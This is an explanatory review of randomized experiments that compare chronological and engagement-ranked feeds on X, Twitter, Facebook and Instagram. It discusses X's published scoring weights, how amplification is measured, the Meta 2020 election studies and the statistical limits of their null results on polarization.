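# What randomized experiments on chronological and algorithmic feeds show about default objectives

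## How feeds are ranked and what the experiments compare

A social media feed is the list of posts that a platform such as Facebook, Instagram or X shows a user. Early feeds mostly listed posts from accounts the user followed, newest first. Twitter (now X) worked roughly this way until 2016, when it introduced a ranked feed. Other large platforms made similar changes, and most now use a ranking system that estimates how each user will react to each post and orders the feed accordingly.

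Critics often complain that ranking rewards outrage and sharpens political hostility. Others often reply that users like outrage and the ranking merely reflects what they like. Observation alone rarely settles the matter. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) point out in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content* that emotional posts may draw more reactions because the ranking promotes them, or because users chose to follow accounts that write them.

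Since the late 2010s, platforms and outside researchers have run experiments that move some users to a feed arranged by time, in random order or by some other goal, and leave other users on their existing feed. The experiments compare what the two groups see, how long they stay and what they think of the opposing political party. Every platform has to choose a goal for the feeds of users who never change their settings, and the results bear on that choice.

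### Gathering the posts

X's ranking system is the easiest to examine because the company published much of its code in March 2023 and again in 2026. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes the 2023 system. Each time a user requested the main feed, X gathered about 1,500 posts, about half of them from accounts the user followed. It found the rest by looking at communities of users and at who interacted with whom. A simple statistical model narrowed down this set, and a larger neural network then evaluated each remaining post.

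A feed's candidate pool is the set of posts it may show, before any ordering. In the documentation for its newer system, X (2026) describes a pool with the same two parts. One component supplies recent posts from followed accounts. Another searches the whole platform for posts that match the user's past activity. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts from blocked or muted accounts and posts the user has already seen. The same model then scores all remaining posts, whether or not the user follows the author.

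### Scoring them

For each candidate, the model estimates the probability of several reactions: that this user will like the post, reply to it, repost it and so on. The platform gives each reaction a weight. The score multiplies each probability by its weight and adds up the results:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p is the predicted probability of one reaction and w is the weight of that reaction. Posts with higher scores go higher in the feed. In 2023 a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. No major platform had published such a formula before, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan noted that year in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*

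Take two invented posts and one user. The first post asks which bus route the city should cut. The model gives it a 4% chance of a reply from this user, a 1% chance of a repost and a 5% chance of a like. The second is a photograph of a sunset, with a 1% chance of a reply, 10% of a repost and 40% of a like. Under the 2023 weights the scores are:

- Bus question: 13.5 × 0.04 + 1.0 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.575
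- Sunset: 13.5 × 0.01 + 1.0 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.435

The bus question comes first. The weights that X published in August 2026 cut the value of a reply to 5.0. Change that one number, leave the rest alone, and the order reverses:

- Bus question: 5.0 × 0.04 + 1.0 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.235
- Sunset: 5.0 × 0.01 + 1.0 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.350

The user is the same and so are the predictions. For this pair the order flips once the reply weight drops below about 8.8.

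A new weight can reverse the order of a particular pair of posts and still leave most of the feed unchanged. Li and Gao applied the 2026 weights in a simulation they built from X posts about the 2024 US election. The new order had a rank correlation of 0.995 with the old one, where 1 would mean an identical order.

The weights apply to predictions about one viewer, and the formula has no term for the reactions a post has already collected. Some weights are negative, which pushes down posts that the viewer seems likely to mute, block or report. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Peter Mick, an X user who goes through each code release with an AI model, found in early December 2026 that a like had a weight of 0.708 and a tap on "not interested" had a weight of −55.72. At those values, a 0.5% chance of "not interested" lowers a post's score about as much as a 40% chance of a like raises it.

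Li and Gao distinguish the score's probabilities, which are forecasts that can be right or wrong, from its weights, which are the platform's judgment about how much each reaction should count. In practice the distinction is a little blurry. A developer who read the August 2026 code with the help of AI says in JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* that the weights also correct for how common each action is. User reports, for example, are so rare that a small weight on them would never affect the ranking.

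The algorithm then adjusts the sum. According to the same developer's reading, a post from an account the user does not follow keeps only 75% of its score. If a stranger had asked the bus question, this discount would have lowered its score from 0.575 to 0.431, just below the sunset post, even with the old reply weight. To keep one busy account from filling the screen, an author's second post keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%, down to a floor of 25% for later posts. In 2023 Twitter also multiplied the scores of paying subscribers by two to four. Narayanan warned in his Knight First Amendment Institute piece that this does not mean two to four times the audience, because reach is not proportional to score.

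### What the default aims at

The default objective is the goal a ranking system is set to optimize for users who change no settings. On X, it is the goal of the For You feed, which users see when they open the app, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. On nearly every large platform, the default objective is mainly engagement, meaning likes, replies, shares, time spent and other actions the platform can record as they happen. An engagement-ranked feed orders posts by predictions of these actions.

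In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, Narayanan gives a practical reason for ranking feeds by engagement. A company may want advertising revenue, satisfied users who come back, and perhaps some civic benefit, but nobody can measure how much showing one post to one person adds to any of these. Engagement can be measured for every post. Engineers know it is a proxy, which is one reason they add so many other rules to the basic score.

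The proxy also differs between platforms and over time. Facebook has used a weighted average of likes, other reactions, reshares and comments. YouTube ranked by clicks before 2012, when misleading thumbnails spread across the site, and now ranks by how long it expects a person to watch. X adjusts its weights almost monthly. According to Mick, the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in December. An experiment on "the algorithm" therefore tests one company's version at one date, and its results may not apply to a later version with different weights.

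### Feeds to compare it with

To measure what an engagement-ranked feed does, researchers need a baseline feed to compare it with. The most common baseline is a chronological feed, also called reverse-chronological, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. It makes no predictions about the user, but other people's reactions still shape it. When a followed account reposts a stranger's post, that post usually appears in the feed too, so posts can still spread from person to person.

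A random feed draws posts by chance from a stated pool, without regard to the user's past behaviour. The pool has to be stated because it strongly affects what the user sees. A random sample of yesterday's posts from the accounts someone follows will look familiar to that person, unlike a random sample of everything on the platform in the same language.

"Non-profiled feed" is a legal term for any feed that does not use a profile of the user. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer one. A chronological feed is one kind. Another would be a list of the day's most-liked posts in a country, which would be identical for everyone but still ranked by engagement.

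Amplification is how much more often a kind of post appears in one feed than in the baseline, so the choice of baseline affects the result. If political posts make up 10 of every 100 posts in the baseline and 15 of every 100 in the ranked feed, the ranked feed amplifies political posts by 50%. Against a baseline with 15 political posts per 100, the same ranked feed shows no amplification. This is one reason researchers dispute whether a chronological feed can serve as a neutral standard.

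### Two changes in one switch

Moving a user from the default feed to a chronological one usually changes the pool of candidate posts as well as their order. In the notes to its 2023 code, X said that about 50% of For You posts come from followed accounts. The chronological feed drops the other half, except for any posts that followed accounts repost.

Pool and order can combine in four ways:

| Pool | Newest first | By predicted engagement |
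|---|---|---|
| Followed accounts only | Chronological feed | Followed accounts, ranked |
| Followed accounts and strangers | Newest posts from the wide pool | The default on X |

The usual experiment compares the top left cell of the table with the bottom right one, so it measures the combined effect of ranking and a wider pool of posts. Suppose the first twenty posts include three political posts in the chronological feed and seven in the default feed. Dividing that difference of four between the two causes requires a third group of users. If this group sees only followed accounts, but in order of predicted engagement, and gets four political posts, then ranking accounts for one of the extra posts and the wider pool for three. The split might be different if the third group instead saw the wider pool in chronological order, since ranking can have a larger effect when there are more posts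 to choose from.

The lesson for default objectives depends on how much of the effect comes from strangers' posts and how much from the order of posts. If most of it comes from strangers' posts, a platform could get much of the effect by narrowing the pool while still ranking for engagement, but this would do little if most of it comes from the order.

How much a switch to a chronological feed changes the pool of posts also depends on the platform. Narayanan wrote in 2023 that Facebook still drew its candidate posts mainly from friends and followed pages, though this was changing, while TikTok's main feed made little use of the accounts a person follows. The switch would therefore change the pool modestly on Facebook and almost completely on TikTok. Order matters even when the pool is fixed. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds, so most posts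 were ranked too low to be seen, which had much the same effect as removing them.

### How the experiments measure an effect

Random assignment means chance decides which feed each participant gets. With enough participants, the groups start out alike in age, politics and habits, so a later difference between them comes either from the feed or from luck. The control group stays on the feed used for comparison, usually the platform's default.

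Some studies compare feeds without assigning people to them. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues showed each of 806 Twitter users the first ten posts from their engagement-ranked feed and the first ten from their chronological feed, shuffled together, and asked about each post. An audit like this measures what each feed selects and how people react as they read it, but to measure the effects of several weeks on a different feed, researchers have to assign people to feeds for that long.

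Some participants in these experiments do not use the feed they are assigned. Suppose 70% of the users assigned to a chronological feed use it, 10% of the control group switch to it, and the two groups' average outcomes differ by 3 points on some scale. This difference is the intention-to-treat effect, which compares the assigned groups whether or not people complied. Dividing it by the 60-percentage-point gap in use (3 / 0.6) gives 5 points, the effect on compliers, who use the chronological feed if assigned to it and otherwise do not. This calculation is valid only if assignment affects people only through the feed they use. The intention-to-treat effect is closer to what a platform would see if it changed a setting that users can change back, while the complier effect is closer to what the feed does to those who use it.

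Nearly all of these experiments change the feed for a few users while everyone else, including most of the people who post, keeps the old one. Narayanan describes social media as a system full of feedback, and gives the example of US politicians becoming less civil because uncivil posts drew more attention. An experiment on a small share of readers barely changes this incentive, so it estimates how a different feed affects a reader when people still write the posts that the current system encourages.

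Researchers report each estimate with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that, over many repeated experiments, 95% of such ranges would contain the true effect. The interval's width matters as much as its midpoint. An interval from −0.02 to 0.03 rules out all but tiny effects, while one from −0.4 to 0.5 rules out very little. A careless summary would describe both as finding no effect because both include zero.

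To compare outcomes on different scales, researchers divide an effect by the standard deviation (s.d.), a measure of how widely the outcome varies. An effect of 0.1 s.d. is small, moving a person from the middle of a bell-shaped distribution to about the 54th percentile. The s.d. can describe variation among people or among posts. Milli and colleagues, using the s.d. among chronological posts, found that posts in the engagement-ranked feed expressed 0.24 s.d. more hostility toward the reader's political opponents. This result describes the posts, and a change of the same size in people's own attitudes would be more surprising.

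The attitude these experiments measure most often is affective polarization, the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other. Researchers usually measure it with a feeling thermometer, on which respondents rate each party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm), with 50 as neutral. Someone who rates their own party 75 and the other party 20 has a gap of 55. If those ratings later move to 70 and 20, the gap shrinks to 50 only because the person feels less warm toward their own party. The rating of the other party is therefore worth reading separately from the gap.

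Milli and colleagues asked readers how they felt about each political side after reading a particular post. That feeling may fade within hours, so a thermometer question asked several weeks later could miss it completely.

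## The platforms' own tests: Twitter, Facebook and Instagram

When Twitter began ranking its home timeline in 2016, it kept a random 1% of accounts worldwide on the old chronological version as a baseline for tuning its ranking system. It maintained this group for years, adding a random share of new accounts. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), working inside Twitter, used the group to study which politicians and news sources gain most from ranking. Their paper, *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, appeared in PNAS in 2022.

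For comparison they took another random 4% of accounts, which had the ranked timeline like everyone else. In the spring of 2020 the two groups together had about 9.3 million daily users, nearly 2 million of them in the chronological group. The ranked timeline also included tweets from accounts the user did not follow, such as those a followed account had liked, so the groups differed in which tweets could appear as well as in their order.

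The groups were not completely separate. People in the ranked group could choose "latest Tweets first" on their phones, although the app went back to ranking after a period of inactivity. The researchers still counted these people as ranked, so the results are intention-to-treat comparisons. People in the chronological group still received personalized search results, notifications and suggestions of accounts to follow. If they followed those accounts, their chronological feeds became partly personalized too.

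### Counting who saw a party's tweets

Huszár and colleagues measured amplification by the number of people a set of tweets reached. Take all the tweets by one party's legislators. For each day, count the users in that country's chronological group who saw at least one of them, where "saw" means that at least half of the tweet stayed on screen for half a second. Call this number C. Count the same thing in the ranked group and call it R. The amplification for that day is

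a = (R + 1) / (4C + 4) − 1

The 4 adjusts for the ranked group being four times as large, and the added constants keep the fraction defined on days when nobody in the chronological group saw the tweets. If 1,000 chronological users and 8,000 ranked users saw a tweet from the party, then a = 8,001 / 4,004 − 1, or about 100%. A ranked user would be twice as likely as a chronological user to see the party's tweets that day. The researchers then averaged the daily figures.

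The formula counts someone who saw one tweet the same as someone who saw thirty, and it doesn't adjust for how much each group reads. If ranking brings people back to the app more often, nearly any set of tweets will reach more of them, so a positive figure is weak evidence that the system favours a party. The gap between two parties in the same country is more informative, though it also depends on the choice of baseline.

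### Seven countries

The political data came from 3,634 accounts of national legislators in the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Spain, Canada and Germany, between April and mid-August 2020. The algorithmic feed amplified every party in the analysis, some by more than 200%, which means more than three times their audience in the chronological feed.

The researchers then compared the largest mainstream party of the left with its counterpart on the right. The right-wing party had the higher figure in six of the seven countries, and in Germany the difference was not statistically significant. The gap was widest in Canada, where the figure was 43% for the Liberals and 167% for the Conservatives. In Britain it was 112% for Labour and 176% for the Conservatives. Leaving out senior members of the government did not change the results much.

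People usually remember this result, but another in the same paper complicates it. When the researchers calculated amplification separately for each politician in the United States, Britain and Canada, they found no statistically significant link between amplification and party. Some politicians had amplification as high as 400%, and others reached fewer people under ranking than they would have in a chronological feed.

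The two results are compatible because politicians share audiences. Suppose two parties have two politicians each, and in the chronological feed both members of a party reach the same 100 people. Under ranking, after adjusting for group size, each politician reaches 200 people, an amplification of 100%. Party A's politicians both reach the same 200 people, so the party's amplification is also 100%. Party B's politicians reach two separate sets of 200, so the party's reach rises from 100 to 400, an amplification of 300%.

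Something like this may have happened with the right-wing parties. Alternatively, a few very active accounts may have raised the party total, since the group measure is sensitive to them. Either way, the evidence does not show that Twitter's ranking boosted the typical conservative politician more than the typical progressive one.

Far-left and far-right parties, such as Die Linke and AfD in Germany, generally got less amplification than moderate parties in the same country. Being in government made no consistent difference to amplification.

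For news, the researchers looked at about 100 million tweets with links to articles and grouped the sources by political slant, using ratings from AllSides and Ad Fontes Media. Ranking favoured partisan sources over centrist ones, and the right slightly over the left, under the AllSides ratings. Under the Ad Fontes ratings, amplification was relatively low for the left, at 10.5%, and similar across most other categories. The two organisations mostly agree about which outlets are on the right but disagree more about the left, so part of the finding depends on which ratings are used.

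### What the Twitter study leaves open

Huszár and colleagues did not identify the cause of the gap between parties, but they mention that differences in how parties use Twitter might explain it. A system that predicts reactions can produce such a gap without any rule about politics if one side's tweets draw more replies and retweets. The data on reach cannot show whether this happened.

The researchers also declined to call their figures unbiased estimates of the effect of ranking. People on the chronological timeline still saw what friends with ranked timelines retweeted, so ranking affected them indirectly. The researchers' intuition, which is plausible, was that this made the groups more alike and the figures too low. Twitter had also used differences between the two groups to improve its ranking, so the system under study had changed repeatedly, partly in response to the experiment.

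Twitter's policy, legal, investor relations and communications teams reviewed the paper, and any of them could have delayed it. According to the authors, none asked for changes. The authors had recorded their hypotheses in advance, but privately, and these also covered abuse and misinformation. In June 2020 they gave priority to politics because better outside data existed for it. The result predates Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, as the communication researcher Timothy Graham notes. The study measured only what people saw, not whether their opinions or satisfaction changed.

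### Facebook without ranking, 2018

Facebook's best-known test looked at how users behaved. In February 2018, a researcher at the company almost completely turned off News Feed ranking for 0.05% of users. The internal report became public through the Facebook Papers, documents that former product manager Frances Haugen gave to Congress and journalists later obtained. Kantrowitz (2021) reported on it in *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment*, published in the newsletter Big Technology, and Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) quotes the findings at length.

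Engagement fell significantly, but people spent more time scrolling, apparently looking for something interesting. They hid 50% more posts. Content from Facebook Groups rose to the top, and users saw twice as many posts from public pages they did not follow, often because a friend had commented there. Because they scrolled more, they saw more advertisements, and Facebook made more money.

The researcher took the hidden posts as a sign of a worse experience. That may be right, but the number is hard to interpret without knowing how many posts people saw. Someone who hides two of 100 posts and later three of 150 has hidden 50% more posts at the same rate.

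Facebook's ranking normally pushed posts from unfollowed pages far down the feed because users complained about their quality. With ranking off, these posts stayed in the candidate pool and nothing moved them down. The test therefore shows what happens when a company removes ranking from a pool that it built with ranking in mind. A chronological feed limited to friends and followed pages would have left out most of these posts, and users might have liked it better.

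Techdirt argues that the rise in revenue counts against the idea that Facebook ranks posts purely for profit, since a company that cared only about money could have switched ranking off. That argument holds only if the extra revenue would have lasted. Techdirt concedes that annoyed users might eventually leave, and an earlier test suggests the same. ETCentric's *Automated News Feed May Be Good for Facebook and Users* (2021) summarises a Washington Post article on a 2014 internal report titled "Feed ranking is good". In that test, people who could turn ranking off spent less time in their feeds, posted less and logged in less often.

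The two tests had conflicting results on time spent. Perhaps people scroll for longer at first and come back less often later, or perhaps Facebook had changed too much in four years for the results to be comparable. People interacted less in both tests. *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, describes an internal presentation from May 2018 whose author likewise wrote that usage and engagement dropped immediately wherever Facebook disabled ranking.

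The same presentation gives reason for some caution about Facebook's internal research. Its author said colleagues often took the value of ranking as "an article of faith", and listed drawbacks. Ranking hides posts from friends who have little in common with a user, so adding more such friends has almost no downside for the user. The author thought this discouraged personal posts and helped bad content spread farther. Other employees disagreed in the comments.

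The researcher wrote the 2018 account for colleagues and had no obvious reason to mislead them. The sample was probably large, since Facebook had about two billion monthly users and 0.05% of them would be about a million people. But Techdirt's account does not give the length of the test, the method of choosing users or any margin of error. The fall in engagement is fairly credible because other internal work found it too. The 50% figure and the extra revenue rest on one leaked report, and neither is a reliable guide to what a permanent change would do.

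### Mosseri's figures for Instagram

Even less is public about the figures that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, gave in September 2026. He was speaking to Australian journalists two days after their government proposed a law to let users opt out of algorithmic feeds, as Fortune's *Australia vows to hold big tech companies to account on social media* (2026) reported. He spoke at the launch of "Algo Confessions", a series in which celebrities discuss how algorithms help them explore their interests, according to Hutchinson's *Instagram Chief warns against eliminating algorithms* (2026).

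Constantin (2026), in *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*, reports Mosseri as saying that engagement can fall by as much as 50% on a chronological feed and that satisfaction scores drop steeply. Schoon (2026), in *Instagram chief thinks a chronological feed is 'much worse'*, quotes him more fully. Mosseri added that companies, brands and publishers overwhelm the feed and drown out creators and, even more, friends, and that people miss more content and spend much less time on the app.

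Only the first of these claims includes a number, and "as much as" makes that number the top of a range. The claim would be true even if engagement halved in only one group of users and barely changed in the rest. Neither Constantin nor Schoon reports what Mosseri counted as engagement, how long the change lasted, or whether Instagram had assigned people to the chronological feed at random. Random assignment matters because people who choose such a feed may be trying to use Instagram less, and their engagement might have fallen anyway.

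The claim about brands and publishers has better support. A chronological feed gives the most space to whoever posts most. Someone who follows ten brands that each post five times a day and 100 friends who each post once every ten days will get 50 posts a day from brands and ten from friends. On Twitter, Milli and colleagues found that news outlets were much more dominant in the chronological timeline than in the ranked one.

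Constantin accepts the point but blames Instagram, arguing that professional accounts post so much because the ranked feed rewarded them for it. If so, a test that moves a few users to a chronological feed will overstate how crowded such feeds would be in the long run, because brands keep posting for the majority who still have the ranked feed. But brands might post even more if volume were the only way to be seen. In either case, a platform could limit the number of posts per account and show the remaining posts in chronological order, without predicting anything about the user.

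Constantin's main reply to Mosseri is that less engagement and less time on the app do not harm users. The Australian government regards heavy use as part of the problem, so it would consider a fall in use a success. Hutchinson (2026), in *Australia’s proposed algorithmic opt-out gets pushback*, reports that Annika Wells, the communications minister, similarly said that platforms optimize for engagement and attachment rather than well-being.

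A fall in engagement does not seem to show by itself that users are worse off, and it does not show that they are better off either. Total engagement falls both when someone stops watching strangers' videos at midnight and when someone misses a friend's news. Satisfaction is closer to what users care about, so a steep drop in it would matter even if engagement is a poor measure of welfare. But Mosseri gave no figure to support his claim that satisfaction drops steeply.

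## Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 US election

Mosseri gave no method for his figures, and Facebook's 2018 test became public only through a leak. An experiment on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 presidential election is much more fully documented, in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* by Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023). The researchers moved some volunteers to a chronological feed from September 24 to December 23 and left the others on the default engagement-ranked feed.

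People with the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of posts, but their political attitudes hardly differed from the control group's. Researchers disagree about how much this null result shows, partly because Meta changed the control group's feed during the experiment.

### Recruiting the volunteers

The experiment belonged to the US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study, a joint project of Meta and outside academics. Iyer (2023) describes the recruitment in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. Survey invitations appeared at the top of users' feeds in August 2020. Participants had to be at least 18, live in the United States and give informed consent. The researchers asked them to complete five surveys, share data about their activity on the platform and allow passive tracking of their internet use elsewhere. They could withdraw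 at any time.

Very few people accept such an invitation. In a companion experiment on reshared posts, which recruited the same way, 193,880 Facebook users consented, 1.3% of those who saw the invitation. The chronological-feed experiment covered about 23,000 people on Facebook, according to two members of the research team (González-Bailón and Lazer, 2023, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?*). A separate sample took part on Instagram.

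The volunteers were not typical users. In another companion experiment, reported by Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, about half the participants had a college degree, 54% were Democrats or leaned that way, and participants used Facebook more than most people do. The control groups in that experiment and the chronological-feed experiment have the same average exposure figures, to the decimal, so the two experiments probably shared a control group.

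The researchers weighted the survey answers so that the sample resembled Facebook's monthly users in predicted ideology, number of friends, days active and other traits. Weighting can do little about traits that Facebook cannot measure, including any that led one person in 75 to agree to three months of tracking.

Two of the five surveys came before the switch. The other three ran in mid-October, from November 4 to 18, and from December 9 to 23. Under a stopping rule borrowed from clinical trials, Nyhan and colleagues would have ended their experiment before the election if participants' welfare had changed much more than expected.

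### Meta's part in the study

Researchers inside Meta started the project. They approached Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University, according to the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*. Stroud and Tucker then chose 15 more academics. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, a paper from the project, discloses that Meta paid the research costs.

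Several safeguards protected the academics' independence. They took no pay from Meta and registered their analysis plan before the data were available. The lead academic authors had the final say on the plan and the text, and Meta had agreed that it could not block publication.

But Meta ran the experiment on its own systems and used its own classifiers to label posts as political or uncivil. Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin, whom the project had invited to observe and report on it, praised the studies as rigorous and carefully checked. He also concluded, as Iyer reports, that Meta had "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers."

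These protections mainly guard against a company suppressing or rewriting an unwelcome result. The academics still may not know everything the company is doing to the default feed at the time, which became important later.

### Less time on the platforms

The chronological feed cut time spent on Facebook by 21%, according to *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions* (Eckles, 2023). Dean Eckles, a former Facebook employee who was not involved in the project, had written down a prediction of 8% before he saw the results. He based it partly on a leaked Facebook experiment and a published one from Twitter.

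Iyer gives a much larger figure for the fall, 73%, but this appears to be a mix-up. Members of the control group spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average US monthly user, a difference that reflects who volunteered rather than the effect of the feed.

Eckles suspects the fall was larger than he expected because the experiment lasted so long. People who log in less also post less, so they get fewer likes and comments and have less reason to come back. If he is right, a test of a few days would miss most of the fall, which might help explain why time spent rose in Facebook's 2018 test.

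Participants with the chronological feed also liked, commented and reshared less on both platforms. They moved some of their time to other apps. In an interview with Marketplace, Tucker said that the Facebook group used Instagram more, while the Instagram group turned to TikTok. Iyer puts the increase at 36% for TikTok and 20% for YouTube, or 2.19 and 5.63 hours over the study. Spread over 91 days, that is only about a minute and a half more per day on TikTok and just under four minutes more on YouTube.

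Meta therefore kept part of what Facebook lost. The Instagram result is more relevant to a law that would change the default on one platform but not its rivals, because some users would switch to a rival for a ranked feed. If every large platform had to make the same change, users would no longer have that option, and the experiment cannot show what they would do then.

### A different mix of posts

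Facebook's classifier gave each user a score from 0 for the left to 1 for the right. The score of a page or group was the average score of its audience. Friends, pages and groups at 0.4 or below counted as liberal, and those at 0.6 or above as conservative. A "like-minded" source is one on the user's own side, and every post from it counts, including holiday photographs. The average shares of what people saw on Facebook were:

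| Source of the posts | Ranked feed | Chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 48.1% |
| From the other side | 20.7% | 18.7% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 33.2% |

The chronological feed showed people less content from both like-minded and opposing sources than the ranked feed did, and more from moderate friends and sources with mixed audiences. These results only partly fit the idea that ranking traps people among those who agree with them, because the ranked feed also showed more from opposing sources.

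Guess and colleagues found that the chronological feed increased the shares of political content and of content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. Untrustworthy sources were those that Facebook had repeatedly flagged for misinformation. On Facebook, the share of untrustworthy content rose by more than two-thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half and posts with slurs became rarer.

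Someone worried about misinformation would therefore prefer the ranked feed, while someone worried about incivility would prefer the chronological one. Both kinds of content made up a small share of either feed. On a typical day, a member of Nyhan and colleagues' control group saw 267 posts, including about two from sources that repeatedly posted misinformation and about eight that were uncivil. If the same definitions apply, the chronological feed would have had three or four posts from such sources in every 267, and four or five uncivil posts.

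People also saw fewer posts overall because they spent less time on Facebook. If the number of posts they saw also fell by 21%, a two-thirds rise in the share of untrustworthy posts would mean they saw only about a third more of them in total.

Eckles had predicted a large increase in untrustworthy content because he expected a chronological feed to show more posts from groups and other non-friends, including posts that would normally rank poorly. Similarly, in 2018, posts from pages that users didn't follow became much more common in the feed once it stopped ranking them lower.

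Facebook's default feed combined predictions of engagement with rules that demoted particular sources, and the experiment switched off both. The results therefore do not show that predicting engagement filters out misinformation. A company could use either component without the other, but the experiment did not test how those feeds would perform.

### Polarization, knowledge and voting

Before seeing the data, Guess and colleagues predicted that a chronological feed would reduce polarization on issues and in feelings toward the other party. They also predicted that people using it would know less about the campaign, remember less of the news, and participate less in politics, including by voting.

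The main analysis, which used the survey weights, showed no significant change in either kind of polarization, or in knowledge of the election, knowledge of the news or reported turnout. Cunningham's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* says that this experiment and two companion experiments on Facebook's feed show an effect on affective polarization of less than 0.03 standard deviations.

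Eckles reports that, without weights, the chronological feed lowered participants' news knowledge by 0.035 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.061 to −0.008). The effect was not significant in the main analysis, which used weights. This may be because weighting makes an estimate more representative but less precise, since it counts some people's answers much more than others'.

With so many outcomes, one could easily cross the threshold for statistical significance by chance. The fall in news knowledge is more believable because Eckles had predicted a fall of 0.02 s.d., reasoning that people get some hard news from Facebook that they would not look for elsewhere, and because removing reshared posts also seems to have lowered news knowledge. Even so, 0.035 s.d. is a weak basis for policy, since it is less than a fifth of the 0.2 s.d. that psychologists conventionally call a small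 effect.

### How small an effect could go unnoticed

The standard error of an estimate is the typical size of its chance error, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to each side of the estimate. Eckles puts the standard errors for the survey outcomes at 0.01 s.d. or more, so their intervals extend at least 0.02 s.d. to each side. The interval for news knowledge implies a standard error of about 0.0135.

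An experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors. Here that means 0.028 s.d. at best, and 0.038 s.d. for an outcome measured as precisely as news knowledge. A true effect of 0.02 s.d. on such an outcome would reach significance only about one time in three. The weighted estimates are less precise, so somewhat larger effects could also go undetected.

If the gap in warmth between the two parties has a standard deviation of 40 points, an effect of 0.03 s.d. would be 1.2 points on the thermometer. The results make a change of 5 or 10 points over three months very unlikely, but the experiment could easily have missed a change of one point.

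Whether one point matters depends on the effect of a change that lasts for years and reaches everyone. Cunningham, an economist who worked at Facebook and Twitter, compares the ceiling of 0.03 s.d. with the growth of affective polarization in the United States, which he puts at 1.1 s.d. over 40 years. The experiments changed individual users' feeds for weeks, while the feeds of their friends and family stayed the same. Cunningham's rough guess is that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what such experiments measure.

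He concludes that the results are consistent with social media having caused all of the growth. This seems a little too strong given his own numbers. Twenty times 0.03 is 0.6 s.d., just over half of the 1.1 s.d. growth, and explaining all of it would take a multiplier of about 37. But his main point still holds, since even a quarter of the growth would be a large effect.

Cunningham doubts that social media caused most of the rise in US polarization, for reasons mostly unrelated to these experiments. Polarization had been rising for 20 years before social media existed, and much of the growth since 2014 was among people without internet access. Cable television and talk radio also carry plenty of partisan argument. Other countries use the same platforms but have not seen a similar rise.

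Guess and colleagues gave their own reasons for caution, which Iyer summarizes. The three-month experiment may have been too short, and results may differ outside the United States. As in the Twitter study, people with the chronological feed also kept seeing posts shared by friends with ranked feeds. Milli and colleagues add that the experiment could not measure any effect of ranking on what people write. Switching feeds also could not undo the effects of years of earlier use, and a later experiment on X suggests that ranking can affect whom people follow long after it is turned off.

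The switch also changed several things at once. Participants spent less time on Facebook and saw fewer uncivil posts, which might reduce hostility to the other party, but they also saw a larger share of political and untrustworthy posts, which might increase it. These effects could cancel out, so a null result for the switch as a whole does not mean that each change is harmless. A new default that made only one of these changes might have a different effect.

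Meta drew a more reassuring lesson, emphasizing in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the researchers had found no detectable impact on polarization, political attitudes or beliefs. Solomon Messing, a political scientist at New York University who left Facebook in January 2020, had argued inside the company for this kind of collaboration with academics. In *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, he nonetheless rejects the claim that the results clear Meta, because the data are too noisy to reveal small effects that might build up over time.

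### Sixty-three emergency changes

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, raised the problem that Meta had altered the ranked Facebook feed the control group was using. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary changes to the feed, known as the "break glass" measures, to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes, which made news from untrustworthy sources less visible.

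Bagchi and colleagues checked the effect with a separate Meta dataset on how often users viewed links to particular news articles. They sorted more than a thousand news outlets by the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that grades outlets for factual reporting. Between November 3, 2020 and March 8, 2021, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy outlets was around 24% lower than in the surrounding months. The results were similar with ratings from another company, NewsGuard. Courthouse News reported the researchers' figure as "at least 24%" and said Facebook went back to its previous algorithm in March 2021.

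The study compares periods, so it cannot prove that the emergency changes caused the whole drop. The public doesn't know exactly when most of them took effect or what each one did. But the timing is consistent with that explanation, and the changes were meant to lower the share. If false claims surged after the election, they would have pushed the share up, and the effect of the changes would be larger than the 24% drop.

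Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, which is equivalent to the rise of more than two-thirds from the ranked feed to the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues argue that a considerable part of this gap may come from the emergency changes. If so, readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's ordinary ranked feed protects people from misinformation.

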